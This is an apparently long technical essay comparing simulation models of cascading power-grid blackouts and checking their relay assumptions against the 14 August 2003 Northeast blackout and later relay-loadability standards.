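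The two processes work against each other. When the grid is strong, blackouts and upgrades are rare, so growing demand uses up the spare capacity. The weakened grid then has frequent blackouts, which lead to upgrades. Dobson and colleagues proposed that this balance keeps the grid close to the point at which cascades begin to spread widely, an example of what physicists call self-organized criticality.

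The standard illustration is a sandpile. Someone drops grains on it one at a time, and the slope steepens until sand topples, sometimes starting an avalanche. The pile settles at a slope slightly below the steepest it can hold, where avalanches of all sizes occur. M corresponds to the slope, growing demand to the added sand, line upgrades to gravity, and a cascade to an avalanche. The researchers who proposed the analogy acknowledged that it is loose. An avalanche flattens the slope by itself, whereas a blackout makes the grid stronger only if engineers identify and improve the lines involved.

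### The first run

For the first run, Dobson and colleagues used a standard test grid with 73 buses and 108 lines, made of three identical areas joined by a few lines. They held p0 at 0.001 and p1 at 0.3, though the model allowed both to vary with a line's loading at the start of the day. Each upgrade raised a line's limit by 0.5%. Demand grew by a factor of 1.00005 a day, or about 2% a year, a rate they took from US electricity production between 1985 and 1995. They gave no comparable source for p0 or p1, and researchers fitted p1 to outage records only later.

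The run covered 50,000 days, or about 137 years, and produced 3,926 blackouts. Average line loading settled after about 20,000 days. When Dobson and colleagues repeated the calculation with widely different upgrade factors, the average loading of each line hardly changed.

The run produced about 29 blackouts a year, and the North American records show one every 13 days, or 28 a year. This agreement means little, because the 73-bus test grid is far smaller than the North American grid and p0 partly controls how often blackouts occur.

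The growth and upgrade rates determine how many line upgrades blackouts must trigger. Growing demand cancels a 0.5% upgrade in about 100 days, so each line needs an upgrade about that often to keep its loading steady. Together the 108 lines need slightly more than one upgrade a day. With a blackout every 12.7 days, the average blackout has to involve about 14 lines. Carreras and colleagues gave a general form of this balance in 2004. Neither p0 nor p1 appears in it, so making lines less likely to go out cannot reduce the total number of upgrades, only change how they are divided between frequent small blackouts and rare large ones.

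### A cascade on the four-bus grid

The four-bus grid from the first section shows what p1 can represent. Each of its lines can carry 220 megawatts. Suppose demand at bus 4 is 360 megawatts instead of the usual 300. With every line in service, line 1–4 carries 180 megawatts and the paths through buses 2 and 3 carry 90 each.

Line 2–4 now fails at random. Two-thirds of the power, 240 megawatts, would then have to flow over line 1–4. Redispatch lowers this to 220 megawatts by shedding 30 megawatts of load, and the program then takes line 1–4 out with a probability of 0.3. If that line goes out, only the path through bus 3 remains, which can carry 220 megawatts, so the total load shed rises to 140 megawatts. Lines 1–3 and 3–4 are now both at their limits, and there is a 51% chance that at least one goes out, which would cut off bus 4.

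| Outcome once line 2–4 has failed | Load lost (megawatts) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Line 1–4 stays in service | 30 | 0.70 |
| Line 1–4 goes out, path through bus 3 survives | 140 | 0.147 |
| Line 1–4 goes out, then the path through bus 3 | 360 | 0.153 |

A single overload probability is enough for the same initial failure to end in either a minor or a total blackout, and for each outage to raise the risk of another. It also covers many causes of an outage. Line 1–4 might go out because a distance relay treated load as a fault, because the hot wire sagged into a tree, or because an operator disconnected it.

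On an ordinary day with 300 megawatts of demand, the same initial failure leaves 200 megawatts on line 1–4 and 100 on the path through bus 3. Neither is near its limit, so the cascade ends with no load lost. In the earlier example, though, the stuck timer at bus 3 caused a blackout in this situation by tripping line 3–4 at less than half its limit. In OPA, lines 2–4 and 3–4 can both go out on such a day only if they fail independently at the start, which has a probability of one in a million when p0 is 0.001. If line 3–4 instead had a 1% chance of tripping whenever line 2–4 failed, as in the Cornell model, losing both lines would be ten times as likely.

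p1 also does not distinguish fast trips from slow ones. A modeller can raise it to represent relays that act before the operators do, but this also raises it for overloads that operators would have had an hour to correct. The program tests each line separately, so it leaves out common-cause failure, which can make losing a connection less or more likely. If lines 1–3 and 3–4 had relays with the same flaw, so that both tripped or neither did, the chance of losing that path would be 30% instead of 51%. For two parallel lines, the same flaw would raise the chance of losing both from 9% to 30%.

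### The case for leaving out the details

Dobson and colleagues described OPA as a top-down model that "does not seek to reproduce any details of the cascade". It produces a list of lines that could plausibly be involved in a cascade, consistent with the layout of the grid and the limits on its equipment. They chose this approach to isolate the main interactions behind the long-term pattern and to make the program fast enough to simulate more than a century of blackouts.

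The best argument for this choice is that engineers cannot work through long cascades one failure at a time. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues pointed out in *Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts* (2004) that this is possible for the first few likely failures, but not for long sequences of rare events. The 108 lines of the test grid can trip in more than 10²⁰ different sequences of ten. A faster computer would not solve the whole problem, because many of the interactions are unanticipated. Planners already guard against the failures they expect, so large blackouts tend to come from the ones they missed. Even with records, investigators can take months to work out what happened in a real blackout.

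A detailed model contains only the mechanisms that its builders thought of. The Cornell model includes one kind of relay defect and leaves out other kinds, software faults and operators' mistakes. A single probability can cover all of these if modellers estimate it from recorded line outages, which include failures of every kind, whether or not anyone understood them. The estimate is valid only while the mix of causes stays roughly the same, and it doesn't help a utility decide which relay to replace.

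OPA can also represent how the grid changes in response to blackouts. *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment on a 118-bus test grid in which overloaded lines could go out only when at least ten were overloaded, to represent operators who had become better at handling small problems. Small blackouts became rarer, as expected, but after the simulated grid had adjusted, large blackouts were more frequent than before. Dobson and colleagues compared this with putting out every small forest fire, which lets brush build up until one fire becomes enormous.

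Bae and Thorp proved that, on a fixed grid, making a relay less likely to misoperate can never make a blackout more likely. The OPA experiment suggests that this may not hold once people respond to greater reliability by loading the lines more heavily. How far this applies to real grids is uncertain. Carreras and colleagues doubted that a real grid ever reaches a long-term balance, and three years later Dobson and colleagues called it an open question how close real grids are to the one in the simulation.

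### Why the tail cannot separate OPA from the Cornell model

The Cornell model randomizes only the wrong trips of exposed lines that are still within their limits, whereas OPA, once the cascade has begun, randomizes only the outages of overloaded lines, which can be anywhere on the grid.

Despite this, OPA, the Cornell model and CASCADE behave alike as demand rises. Dobson, Chen and colleagues (2002) tested all three in *Examining Criticality of Blackouts in Power System Models with Cascading Events*, and the results were broadly consistent with a critical loading and a power-law tail close to it.

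OPA has two kinds of threshold, one for generators and one for lines. In *Critical points and transitions in an electric power transmission model*, Carreras, Lynch and colleagues (2002) held the grid fixed and raised demand on an artificial tree-shaped network of 382 buses. Load shedding began when demand reached the total capacity of the generators. Line outages began only at 1.45 times that demand, when the flows on some lines reached their limits. The distribution of blackout sizes had a power-law tail when the generator and line thresholds were close together.

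In 2004 Carreras and colleagues switched the slow processes back on, with a new rule for adding generators. The resulting distribution was practically the same as that of a fixed grid at its critical loading. This is the best evidence that the simulated grid moves to the critical point by itself. However, it did so only when spare generating capacity was about equal to the largest daily fluctuation in demand, and the researchers set that ratio. They wrote that nobody can prove beyond doubt that the model shows self-organized criticality.

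The 2007 overview by Dobson and colleagues collected the tail exponents. Each describes how the probability of a blackout of about size x changes with x, so it is 1 lower than the −β of the previous section, which described the probability of a blackout larger than x.

| Source | Exponent | Measure of size |
|---|---|---|
| North American records | −1.3 to −2.0 | various |
| Swedish records | −1.6 | energy |
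| Norwegian records | −1.7 | power |
| New Zealand records | −1.6 | energy |
| Chinese records | −1.8 and −1.9 | energy and power |
| OPA, 382-bus tree network | −1.6 | power |
| Cornell model, 179-bus western grid | −1.6 | power |
| Manchester model, 1,000-bus grid | −1.5 | energy |
| CASCADE | −1.4 | number of failures |

The University of Manchester's model uses the full alternating-current equations and includes unwanted trips of neighbouring lines, unstable generators and voltage collapse. It is the most detailed simulation in the table, and its exponent is within 0.1 of the exponents of CASCADE, OPA and the Cornell model.

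Suppose that each failure causes m further failures on average. If m is below 1, cascades die out, and if it is above 1, they often spread through the whole system. When m is exactly 1, the number of failures in a cascade follows a power law with an exponent of −1.5 for a wide class of such processes. Stuck timers, sagging lines and mistaken operators therefore all lead to an exponent near −1.5 if each failure causes one more on average.

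This fits the view of Chen and colleagues that the tails come from the load-dependent failures the models share. It also means we cannot tell from the tail which account of relays is right. If a model with hidden failures and a model with no relays both give −1.6, finding −1.6 in the records does not favour either.

The match with the records is also looser than it looks, because the exponents from North American data range from −1.3 to −2.0. Blackouts above a given size are twice as common as those above ten times that size at an exponent of −1.3, and ten times as common at −2.0. The data covered only about 15 years, so a model could be wrong by a large factor about the rarest events and still fall within the range. Carreras and colleagues compared one other property, the correlation between blackouts over time, and found it similar to the NERC data for blackouts up to a few years apart.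 But *Evolving Powergrids in Self-Organized Criticality* (2016) noted that most studies in this field had examined only the distribution of sizes.

The tail is still some evidence, because models of spreading overloads do not always produce one. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) found that blackout sizes in the Motter and Lai model, another simple simulation of overloads, often formed two separate groups. The sizes came close to a power law mainly in small networks with barely enough links to stay connected. The records therefore count against some accounts of how overloads spread, but not against OPA or the Cornell model.

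Models with matching tails can also lead to different advice. In the Cornell simulations, large spinning reserves made large blackouts much rarer. When Carreras and colleagues raised the ratio of spare generating capacity to fluctuations in demand on a 94-bus network in OPA, blackouts became less frequent, but the share with more than 15 line outages rose from about 0.1% to 0.7%. At the real rate of one blackout every 13 days, they calculated, a blackout of that size would occur every 5 years instead of every 35. That overstates the difference, because it ignores the fall in the total number of blackouts. Spinning reserve is also not quite the same quantity as spare generating capacity. Even so, a planner who compared only the models' tails would have no basis for choosing between the two answers.

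### Explanations without a critical point

A power-law tail can also arise in a grid that does not drift towards a critical point. In Carlson and Doyle's theory of highly optimized tolerance, the tail results from good design. Stubna and Fowler applied the theory to a 15-year record of outages in the western grid, in *An Application of the Highly Optimized Tolerance Model to Electrical Blackouts* (2003).

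In this theory, engineers have a fixed budget for barriers that stop a blackout from spreading, and they divide it among regions so as to minimise the total expected loss. Stubna and Fowler assumed that a blackout spreads along a line, which makes its size inversely proportional to the resources in its region. If region i has a probability p_i of being where a blackout starts and receives resources r_i, the engineers minimise

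Σ p_i / r_i, with Σ r_i fixed

The best allocation makes r_i proportional to the square root of p_i. A region where trouble is four times rarer gets half the resources, so its blackouts are twice as large. Large blackouts are therefore rare and happen where trouble was too unlikely to justify much protection. The chance of a blackout larger than x falls as x to the power −1, close to the exponent of −1.07 that Chen and colleagues had measured for power lost in the west.

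The theory has two adjustable parameters and fitted the records of both megawatts lost and customers disconnected. The fit improved when Stubna and Fowler allowed for some misallocated resources. However, the exponent of −1 follows directly from the assumption that blackouts spread along a line. Stubna and Fowler also had difficulty establishing how resources on a real grid relate to the size of a blackout. The theory does not depend on relays, a critical loading or the slow growth of demand.

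Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020), in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, offered a simpler explanation for the power law in blackout sizes. City populations also follow a power law, and when a grid splits, the number of people without power depends mostly on the largest city in the part that runs short of supply. They found similar exponents for US city populations and for the number of customers affected by US blackouts. In their model, overloaded lines trip by a fixed rule, and the grid's layout and loading change how common large blackouts are without changing the exponent.

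Nesti and colleagues also simulated the German transmission grid, which had too few buses to reproduce the power law. At moderate loading, nearly 98% of its blackouts involved a single split of the grid, unlike the long chain of small failures in the branching calculation. They doubted that strengthening the network was the most effective response to large blackouts, and suggested investing in local generation and storage so that customers could get through them.

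## The 2003 Northeast blackout as a test of the relay assumptions

If investigators know what tripped each line in a blackout, we can check whether a model's rules could have produced the same trips. This check is useful because we cannot tell from the distribution of blackout sizes which model treats relays correctly.

The blackout of 14 August 2003 is a suitable test case for the relay assumptions. It cut off about 61,800 megawatts of load and an estimated 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force spent more than seven months reconstructing it from relay data, control-room recordings and interviews.

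### FirstEnergy's alarm failure

The blackout began on the lines of FirstEnergy, a utility that supplied Cleveland and Akron. Its control room operators relied on software that raised an alarm whenever a line tripped or a measurement passed its limit. Shortly after 14:14 the alarm program stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up. The program's server failed at 14:41. A backup server took over automatically, but it received the program in its stalled state and failed 13 minutes later. At 15:08 technicians restarted the first server, and its diagnostics showed every process running. The alarm program was still stalled, but the technicians did not check with the operators whether the alarms worked.

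The alarm program had failed before, though never in this way, and FirstEnergy had no second alarm to signal that the first had stopped. The rest of the system kept collecting correct data, so the operators could have found which lines were out by searching the displays, but they did not know they needed to. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, called about a line that had tripped and reclosed. FirstEnergy's operator had no record of the event and dismissed the report. According to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), an operator first told the computer staff at 15:42 that nothing seemed to be updating.

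By then FirstEnergy had lost three 345-kilovolt lines to overgrown trees. None was carrying more than its emergency rating, the load a line may carry for a limited time. Each loss pushed power onto the remaining lines and onto the 138-kilovolt network, where lines overheated and sagged. Sixteen of these smaller lines went out of service, starting at 15:39. One, Dale–West Canton, carried 160 to 180% of its normal rating for about 20 minutes before it sagged into a tree at 16:05:55. Two seconds later the Sammis–Star line tripped, which cut the last 345-kilovolt route from southeastern to northern Ohio.

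### Why the Sammis–Star relay tripped

The relays on the lines that touched trees cleared real short circuits, as relays are meant to, but Sammis–Star tripped without one. Losing Dale–West Canton had increased its load while the voltage was already low, and the combination triggered its zone 3 element, the backup for distant faults. The Task Force wrote that the relay "operated as it was designed to do". The trip also did not save the wires from overheating. NERC noted that the line's rating came from substation equipment, so sag was not a concern.

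For a three-phase line, the size of the impedance that a relay measures is

|Z| = V² / S

where V is the voltage between the wires and S is the apparent power. Apparent power combines real power, which does useful work, with reactive power, which flows back and forth to sustain the electric and magnetic fields in equipment. With V in kilovolts and S in megavolt-amperes (MVA), Z comes out in ohms. At 345 kilovolts and 1,000 MVA, Z is 119 ohms. If the voltage falls to 90% and the load rises to 1,500 MVA, Z is 64 ohms, a little over half as much.

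Whether 64 ohms lies inside zone 3 also depends on how much of the flow is reactive. The first section treated each zone's threshold as a single number, but on many distance relays it varies with the angle θ of the impedance, which grows with the reactive share:

threshold = R × cos(α − θ)

Here R is the zone's longest reach and α is the angle at which it occurs, usually close to the line's impedance angle. On a graph of resistance against reactance, this threshold is a circle through the origin. This shape makes the relay sensitive to faults, whose impedance is mostly reactance, and tolerant of ordinary load, which is mostly real power.

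Suppose that R is 100 ohms and α is 75 degrees. Both settings are invented.

| Condition | Z (ohms) | θ | Threshold (ohms) | Inside zone 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 345 kV, 1,000 MVA, little reactive power | 119 | 5° | 34 | No |
| 90% voltage, 1,500 MVA, much reactive power | 64 | 30° | 71 | Yes |
| Same real power in a DC power flow | 92 | 0° | 26 | No |

Between the first row and the second, Z falls and the threshold rises until they meet. Reactive power increases about ninefold, similar to the Task Force's finding that reactive flow on Sammis–Star was almost ten times its level earlier in the day. The third row describes the same overload as the second, but a DC power flow holds the voltage at its nominal value and has no reactive power. A modeller who added this relay to a DC model would therefore find it far from tripping.

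The real values were close to those in the second row. NERC reported that fault recorders measured 2,850 amperes on the line just before it tripped, and the Task Force gave the voltage at Star substation as 90.8% when the line was at 120% of its rating. These figures give an impedance of about 63 ohms at the Star end, or slightly less if the voltage had fallen further by the time the line tripped.

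A zone 3 element waits one or two seconds before it trips. Sammis–Star tripped two seconds after Dale–West Canton, which suggests that losing the smaller line pushed the impedance into zone 3 and started the timer. There was no fault for a nearer relay to clear, so the timer ran out.

The Task Force calculated that cutting 1,500 megawatts of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron would have raised the voltage at Star to 95.9% and lowered the line's load to 101% of its rating. By the same arithmetic, the impedance would have risen from about 69 ohms to 86. The investigators concluded that cutting this much demand before Sammis–Star tripped could have prevented the wider blackout.

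### From minutes to seconds

With the southeastern route gone, power could reach northern Ohio only from the southwest of the state, through Michigan, or from Pennsylvania along the south shore of Lake Erie. Two more lines tripped about three minutes later, and the flow from Michigan into FirstEnergy's area jumped from 200 megawatts to 2,300. Ninety seconds after that, lines across Michigan tripped in quick succession, followed by the last 345-kilovolt line between northern Ohio and Pennsylvania.

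Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit could now draw power from the rest of the grid only through Ontario. A surge of up to 3,700 megawatts ran anticlockwise around Lake Erie, through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario into Michigan. Relays on the lines from Pennsylvania to New York responded to the surge as they would to a fault. By 16:10:45 an area containing New York, New England and most of Ontario had separated from the rest of the eastern grid. This area had too little generation for its load and broke into islands, several of which collapsed. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

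The table covers the 345-kilovolt trips that the Task Force listed as key events between the first tree contact in this sequence and the separation of Ohio from Pennsylvania. The last column is relevant to the Cornell model's exposure rule, discussed later.

| Time | Line | Reason for the trip | Shares an end with a line already out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:05:41 | Harding–Chamberlin | Tree, at 44% of emergency rating | – |
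| 15:32:03 | Hanna–Juniper | Tree, at 88% | No |
| 15:41:35 | Star–South Canton | Tree, at 93% | No |
| 16:05:57 | Sammis–Star | Zone 3 | Yes |
| 16:08:59 | Galion–Ohio Central–Muskingum | Ground fault, then zone 3 | No |
| 16:09:06 | East Lima–Fostoria Central | Zone 3 | No |
| 16:10:36.2 | Argenta–Battle Creek | Zone 2 set like zone 3 | No |
| 16:10:36.3 | Argenta–Tompkins | Zone 2 set like zone 3 | Yes |
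| 16:10:36.8 | Battle Creek–Oneida | Zone 2 or zone 3 | Yes |
| 16:10:38.2 | Hampton–Pontiac | Relay action as Michigan split | No |
| 16:10:38.4 | Thetford–Jewell | Relay action as Michigan split | No |
| 16:10:38.6 | Erie West–Ashtabula–Perry | Zone 3 | No |

The first three gaps between trips lasted from 9 to 27 minutes, and the last five lasted less than two seconds each. The Task Force blamed much of this acceleration on the zone 3 relays and the zone 2 relays set like them. It estimated that without these relays, each overloaded line might have stayed in service for as long as 20 to 30 minutes before sagging into something below, and that the grid would probably have remained stable during that time. Somebody might then have recognised the problem and shed load.

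That last step is doubtful for FirstEnergy. Its operators suspected from 15:42 that their grid was in trouble, but they shed no load in the 24 minutes before the Sammis–Star line tripped. Extra time would have helped only if they, or someone in a neighbouring control room, had used it differently.

### Faults, sound relays and defects

A defective relay, like the one with the stuck timer in the four-bus example, departs from its design or settings. A sound relay can do just as much harm by following its design and settings in conditions its designers did not anticipate. A bench test will reveal a problem only with the defective relay.

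The two also call for different models. Some relays have a defect and an outsider can't tell which, so a probability for each relay is a fair description of what the outsider knows. Whether a sound relay trips is determined by the voltage, the current and its settings, so another sound relay with the same settings will do the same in the same conditions.

The Task Force did not sort the trips this way, so no complete count exists, but its account and NERC's allow a partial one. True faults took out the first three 345-kilovolt lines and many of the sixteen 138-kilovolt lines. The detailed lists of events show that one of the sixteen tripped on overload, another probably did, and five went out together because of a faulty breaker, which probably leaves at most nine with faults of their own. This conflicts with the Task Force's statement that relay data showed all sixteen eventually short-circuiting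 to ground.

Fourteen lines tripped on zone 3 elements, or on zone 2 elements that acted like them. Sammis–Star was the first, and the Task Force counted thirteen more in the next five minutes. All these relays operated according to their settings, though the Galion–Ohio Central–Muskingum line had first tripped on a real fault and reclosed before it tripped on zone 3. Relays that responded to the later power surges also count as having worked properly, but the Task Force gave no total for them.

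No line relays appear to have been defective. The Task Force wrote that the protective relays on transmission lines operated that day as engineers had designed and set them.

The closest thing to a hidden failure was in a circuit breaker at West Akron substation. So many 138-kilovolt lines had gone out by 15:59 that the 69-kilovolt network, which normally receives power from them, began to supply them instead. A relay that detects reversed flow signalled a breaker to open, although there was no fault. NERC's investigators believed that the breaker was slow to respond. A backup scheme, which treats a slow breaker as a failed one, then tripped the five lines still connected to the substation. This resembles a hidden failure because a breaker can be slow for years without anyone noticing until a relay signals it to open. At Canton Central, a quarter of an hour earlier, another breaker had failed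 to clear a fault on a 138-kilovolt line, and the grid lost two large transformers as a result.

Generators are harder to classify. The Task Force counted 29 that tripped between the loss of Sammis–Star and the split between Ohio and Pennsylvania, 50 in the next seven seconds, and 431 after the Northeast had separated. For about 40% of them, there was no useful information about the cause. Some had relays set to disconnect them when the voltage fell to a threshold of 90% or higher, although the Task Force saw no need for one above 80%. In New Brunswick, the surge set off an automatic scheme meant to disconnect generators when a link to New England fails. The scheme disconnected 380 megawatts while the link was intact, which was a misoperation but isn't evidence of a broken part.

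The 1994 definition of a hidden failure complicates this, because it includes inappropriate settings. Several zone 2 relays in Michigan reached more than 200% past the line they protected, with no deliberate delay. After the blackout, the utility that maintained those at Argenta cut their reach from 88 ohms to 55. For a modeller, it makes more sense to class these relays as sound, although the old setting could be called a defect that the blackout exposed. The relays would have passed any test against their settings, and their trips depended on the state of the grid, not on chance. They also shared a setting policy, so it would be a mistake to treat each one as an independent risk. The Task Force aptly described the zone 2 and zone 3 relays together as a "common mode of failure", although none of them was broken.

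Defective relays were not necessarily rare on the same grid. A FirstEnergy vice-president told investigators that the Hanna–Juniper line had tripped six times in 2001. He attributed three of those trips to the line's own protection (one relay failure and two misoperations of the relay scheme) and one to lightning. The other two had no known cause. The longest of the six outages lasted 34 minutes.

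### What the Cornell model could reproduce

Suppose the Cornell model starts with Harding–Chamberlin as its random first trip. The Task Force's modelling showed every line within its normal limit after that loss, so no line would trip on overload. The program would then give each line that shares an end with Harding–Chamberlin about a 1% chance of tripping wrongly. Hanna–Juniper is not one of those lines. The simulated cascade would most likely end with only Harding–Chamberlin out and no load lost.

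Most of the later trips also break the exposure rule. Of the eleven later trips in the table, only three involved a line that shared an end with one already out, and in only two of those was it the line that had tripped immediately before. The comparison is rough because it relies on substation names and omits the 138-kilovolt lines. Still, the pattern makes sense, because Barnes and colleagues' finding that regions of vulnerability rarely extend past adjacent lines applies to defective relays, which need a nearby event to expose them. A sound relay has no such region and will trip wherever the impedance falls far enough, even if the last outage was two hundred miles away.

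The model's overload rule matches the blackout better. Sammis–Star went above its rating as soon as Star–South Canton was out, so the model would trip it at once. This is the right line for roughly the right reason, but 24 minutes early. The rule would also trip the two Ohio lines that followed, and the line from Perry to Pennsylvania, which was at 130% of its normal rating in the Task Force's simulation. But it would also trip Dale–West Canton immediately, and that line lasted 20 minutes at a much higher overload.

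The lines into eastern Michigan from the west and north fit neither rule well. According to the Task Force's simulation, they were below their ratings when they tripped. Elsewhere the investigators wrote that the zone 2 and zone 3 relays tripped after each line overloaded, which is hard to reconcile with the simulation. In the model, Argenta–Tompkins and Battle Creek–Oneida could trip as exposed lines, with a probability of 1% each, but the sequence cannot start at Argenta–Battle Creek.

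We can also read the probability of the Sammis–Star trip off the misoperation curve. NERC put the current at 130% of the line's emergency rating of 2,193 amperes. With p at 0.01, the curve gives

0.01 + 0.99 × (1.30 − 1) / 0.4 ≈ 0.75

or a 75% chance. That number is less solid than it looks. FirstEnergy rated the line at 1,310 MVA, which corresponds to the 2,193 amperes. Its neighbours and the regional coordinators were using an emergency rating of 1,076 MVA, and on that basis the line was at 158% and the curve makes the trip certain. The Cornell model also measures power and not current. If we take the voltage as 90.8%, the line was carrying about 1,550 MVA, or 118% of FirstEnergy's rating, and the probability falls to 46%.

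The curve would not have affected the result anyway, because the program trips overloaded lines before it checks for misoperations. Sammis–Star had also already had its one chance to misoperate, when Star–South Canton went out on the other side of Star substation. The model can therefore lose Sammis–Star only through the overload rule, which does not involve defective relays. This happens to match the actual event, in which a defective relay did not cause the trip.

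### What OPA could reproduce

OPA does not require outages to be next to each other, so it avoids the problem with the exposure rule. But the three lines that touched trees were at 44%, 88% and 93% of their ratings, so OPA could not have treated them as overloaded, and p1 does not apply. Each would have to fail at the start, with probability p0. At the 2001 value of 0.001, the chance that these three lines all fail on the same day is one in a billion.

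If lines failed independently, three of the 73-bus test grid's 108 lines would fail on the same day about once in 15 years, but the three would seldom feed the same city. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* concludes that the three line outages in 2003 were "non-random, common mode failures", because all three resulted from inadequate tree trimming. A model with a single p0 for independent failures leaves out this shared cause.

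OPA next assumes that redispatch brings every flow within its limit, shedding load if nothing else works. FirstEnergy's operators did not do this, and the Task Force found that changing generator output would not have been enough without load shedding. OPA therefore assumes the kind of effective response whose absence let the cascade spread. The Cornell model also redispatches, though less often.

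After OPA reduced the flow on Sammis–Star to the line's limit, it could still trip the line with probability p1, which was 0.3 in the first run. The simulation would then lose the same line that tripped in 2003, but at 100% of its rating instead of 130%, and with far fewer customers connected. A modeller could imitate the alarm failure by switching off redispatch on some days, but that would require another probability besides p0 and p1, for the chance that operators do not know the state of their grid.

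p1 does cover a sound relay that trips on overload, and it is more honest about the cause than a model that attributes every unexpected trip to a defect. But it does not separate fast trips from slow ones, and the Task Force's case against zone 3 rests almost entirely on that difference.

### Voltage, swings and generators

Neither model can represent the last three minutes of the cascade. When the East Lima–Fostoria Central line tripped, its voltage was about 80% of normal, but both models assume 100%. They also calculate only the flows that settle after each outage, whereas the real flows overshot those levels. In roughly a second, the flow between Ontario and Michigan went from 3,700 megawatts westward to 2,100 megawatts eastward. A line can trip on such a swing even if the flow would have settled at a safe level.

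The swings affected long lines most. Two lines from Homer City in Pennsylvania into New York, 177 and 207 miles long, tripped on zone 1. Zone 1 has no timer, and on a long line it covers a wide range of impedances, so a brief swing can enter it. The Task Force credited these trips with helping to separate the part of the grid that blacked out from the part that recovered. Bae and Thorp proved that fewer unwanted trips can never make a blackout more likely, but their proof does not extend to a grid in which a trip can stop a swing from spreading.

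Both models also leave out generator trips. Their generators only adjust output within a range when the program redispatches power. In 2003, 84% of the generator trips came after the Northeast had separated, when each island needed all the generation it had. Other relays were disconnecting customers at the same time, because a falling frequency indicates too little generation. By the Task Force's figures, they cut off more than 25,000 megawatts of load across the affected area. But engineers had not coordinated the settings of many generator relays with this load shedding, and some generators tripped before it could restore the balance. A model that always sheds the smallest sufficient amount of load cannot reproduce this failure.

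Thorp and Wang's New York model comes closer than either, because it calculates the impedance at each relay and lets generators trip. But it gives a relay near zone 3 only a small probability of tripping, and it leaves out the swings because it calculates a steady state after each trip.

### The Task Force's own simulation

The investigators built a much more detailed simulation of this one event. Engineers from across the region started with a steady-state model of the whole eastern grid at 16:05:50 and moved forward in quarter-cycle steps, 240 per second. The model included relays, generator controls, load shedding and the behaviour of customers' equipment. When the final report came out, the simulation had reached 16:10:40. It had taken about 70,000 steps to cover less than five minutes, whereas OPA's first run covered 50,000 days.

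The simulated flows and voltages closely matched the recorded ones up to that point. This is good evidence that the explanation is physically consistent, but weaker evidence that the model could have predicted the cascade, because the engineers used the record to correct the simulation. When the two disagreed, they checked whether a recorder had the wrong time or whether they had overlooked an event.

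They also had poor data. NERC reported that inaccurate models of loads and generators frustrated the attempt, and that a lack of synchronised recorders made it very difficult to put the events in order. The same problem had appeared after the western blackout of August 1996. Dagle's slides from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, *What every power system engineer needs to know*, compared a simulation made after that event with the measured flows and presented the mismatch as a lesson in modelling errors. Some generators in 1996 had responded less than the planning studies assumed.

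The Task Force offered its explanations of the events after 16:10:40 as best hypotheses. It warned that the simulation was so complex that it "may be impossible to ever completely prove" these or other theories about the fast phase. The Task Force had known settings and thousands of recorded events to work from, while someone forecasting the fast phase of a future blackout has neither.

### Whether 2003 counts against hidden-failure models

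A critic could argue that the 2003 blackout refutes the Cornell model, which explains the spread of blackouts partly by defective relays, because this one spread without any known defect in a line relay. It was also the largest of the nine major North American blackouts from 1965 to 2003 that Dagle listed, at about twice the size of the next largest.

Chen and colleagues built the model to match the distribution of sizes over many blackouts, not to replay particular events, and they called the misoperation rule conceptual. Their program also trips overloaded lines, so it will produce many cascades in which no relay misoperates. One real cascade of that kind therefore does not contradict the model.

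Other blackouts did involve real defects. Chen and colleagues cited the 1977 New York blackout for relays that failed to trip. In the same blackout, a bent contact on a relay at Millwood West also tripped a line improperly. In August 1996, the western grid lost the generators at McNary Dam because of incorrectly applied relays.

This defence protects the model from refutation by one event, but it also removes most of what could have supported the model's treatment of relays, because the distribution of blackout sizes looks much the same without any hidden failures. The 2003 record is still relevant to the value of p. Chen and colleagues checked their value by assuming that a typical major disturbance needs five hidden failures. The line relays contributed none in 2003, and at Beck in 1965 the relays operated as set. If the typical number were two instead of five, their formula would give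 a p of about 0.00007 instead of 0.02.

The distinction also affects what a utility should do. In the Cornell model, better relays lower p, but a new relay on Sammis–Star with the same settings would have tripped at the same moment. A shorter zone 3 reach could have kept the line in service longer, but it would have weakened backup protection for distant faults.

An engineer could have predicted this trip, without knowing of any defect, from the relay's settings and a calculation of the voltage and current with the other lines out. But FirstEnergy had not studied what would happen if it lost several lines at once. Dagle's slides list this omission among the root causes of the blackout.

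## New relay rules, misoperation records and more detailed models after 2003

The Sammis–Star relay tripped on load because its settings allowed it to. To prevent a repeat, regulators restricted relay settings through a standard that specifies how much load a relay must tolerate. In the following years, NERC collected counts of misoperations across North America, and some modellers replaced the single trip probability with simulated relays that act on measurements.

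### The relay loadability rule

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the US transmission grid, approved the first version of the rule, PRC-023-1, in *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2010). This was more than six years after the blackout. The rule applies to distribution companies and the owners of transmission lines and generators.

NERC's *PRC-023-6* requires the owner of a relay to meet one of 13 criteria at each end of a line. Under the first, the relay must not operate at or below 150% of the line's highest seasonal rating. If the line has ratings for several durations, the owner uses the one closest to four hours. The owner checks the setting at 85% of normal voltage, with an angle of 30 degrees between voltage and current. The relay must still protect the grid reliably against every fault.

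Both test conditions bring the relay closer to tripping, as low voltage and reactive flow did on Sammis–Star. The impedance at the test point is

|Z| = 0.85 × V / (√3 × 1.5 × I)

where V is the normal voltage between the wires and I is the rated current. For Sammis–Star, V was 345 kilovolts. If we treat FirstEnergy's emergency rating of 2,193 amperes as the four-hour rating, |Z| is about 51 ohms. A relay that met the criterion could not have tripped at 51 ohms or more at that angle. The impedance in 2003 was about 63 ohms, so the line would probably have stayed in service for longer.

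The hypothetical relay from the previous section, with a longest reach of 100 ohms at 75 degrees, would fail this test. Its threshold at 30 degrees is 71 ohms, and its owner would have to cut the longest reach to about 73 ohms to bring that threshold down to 51. The relay would then trip at an impedance of 63 ohms only if the angle were above 46 degrees, where the line carries more reactive than real power. It would also lose more than a quarter of its reach for detecting distant faults.

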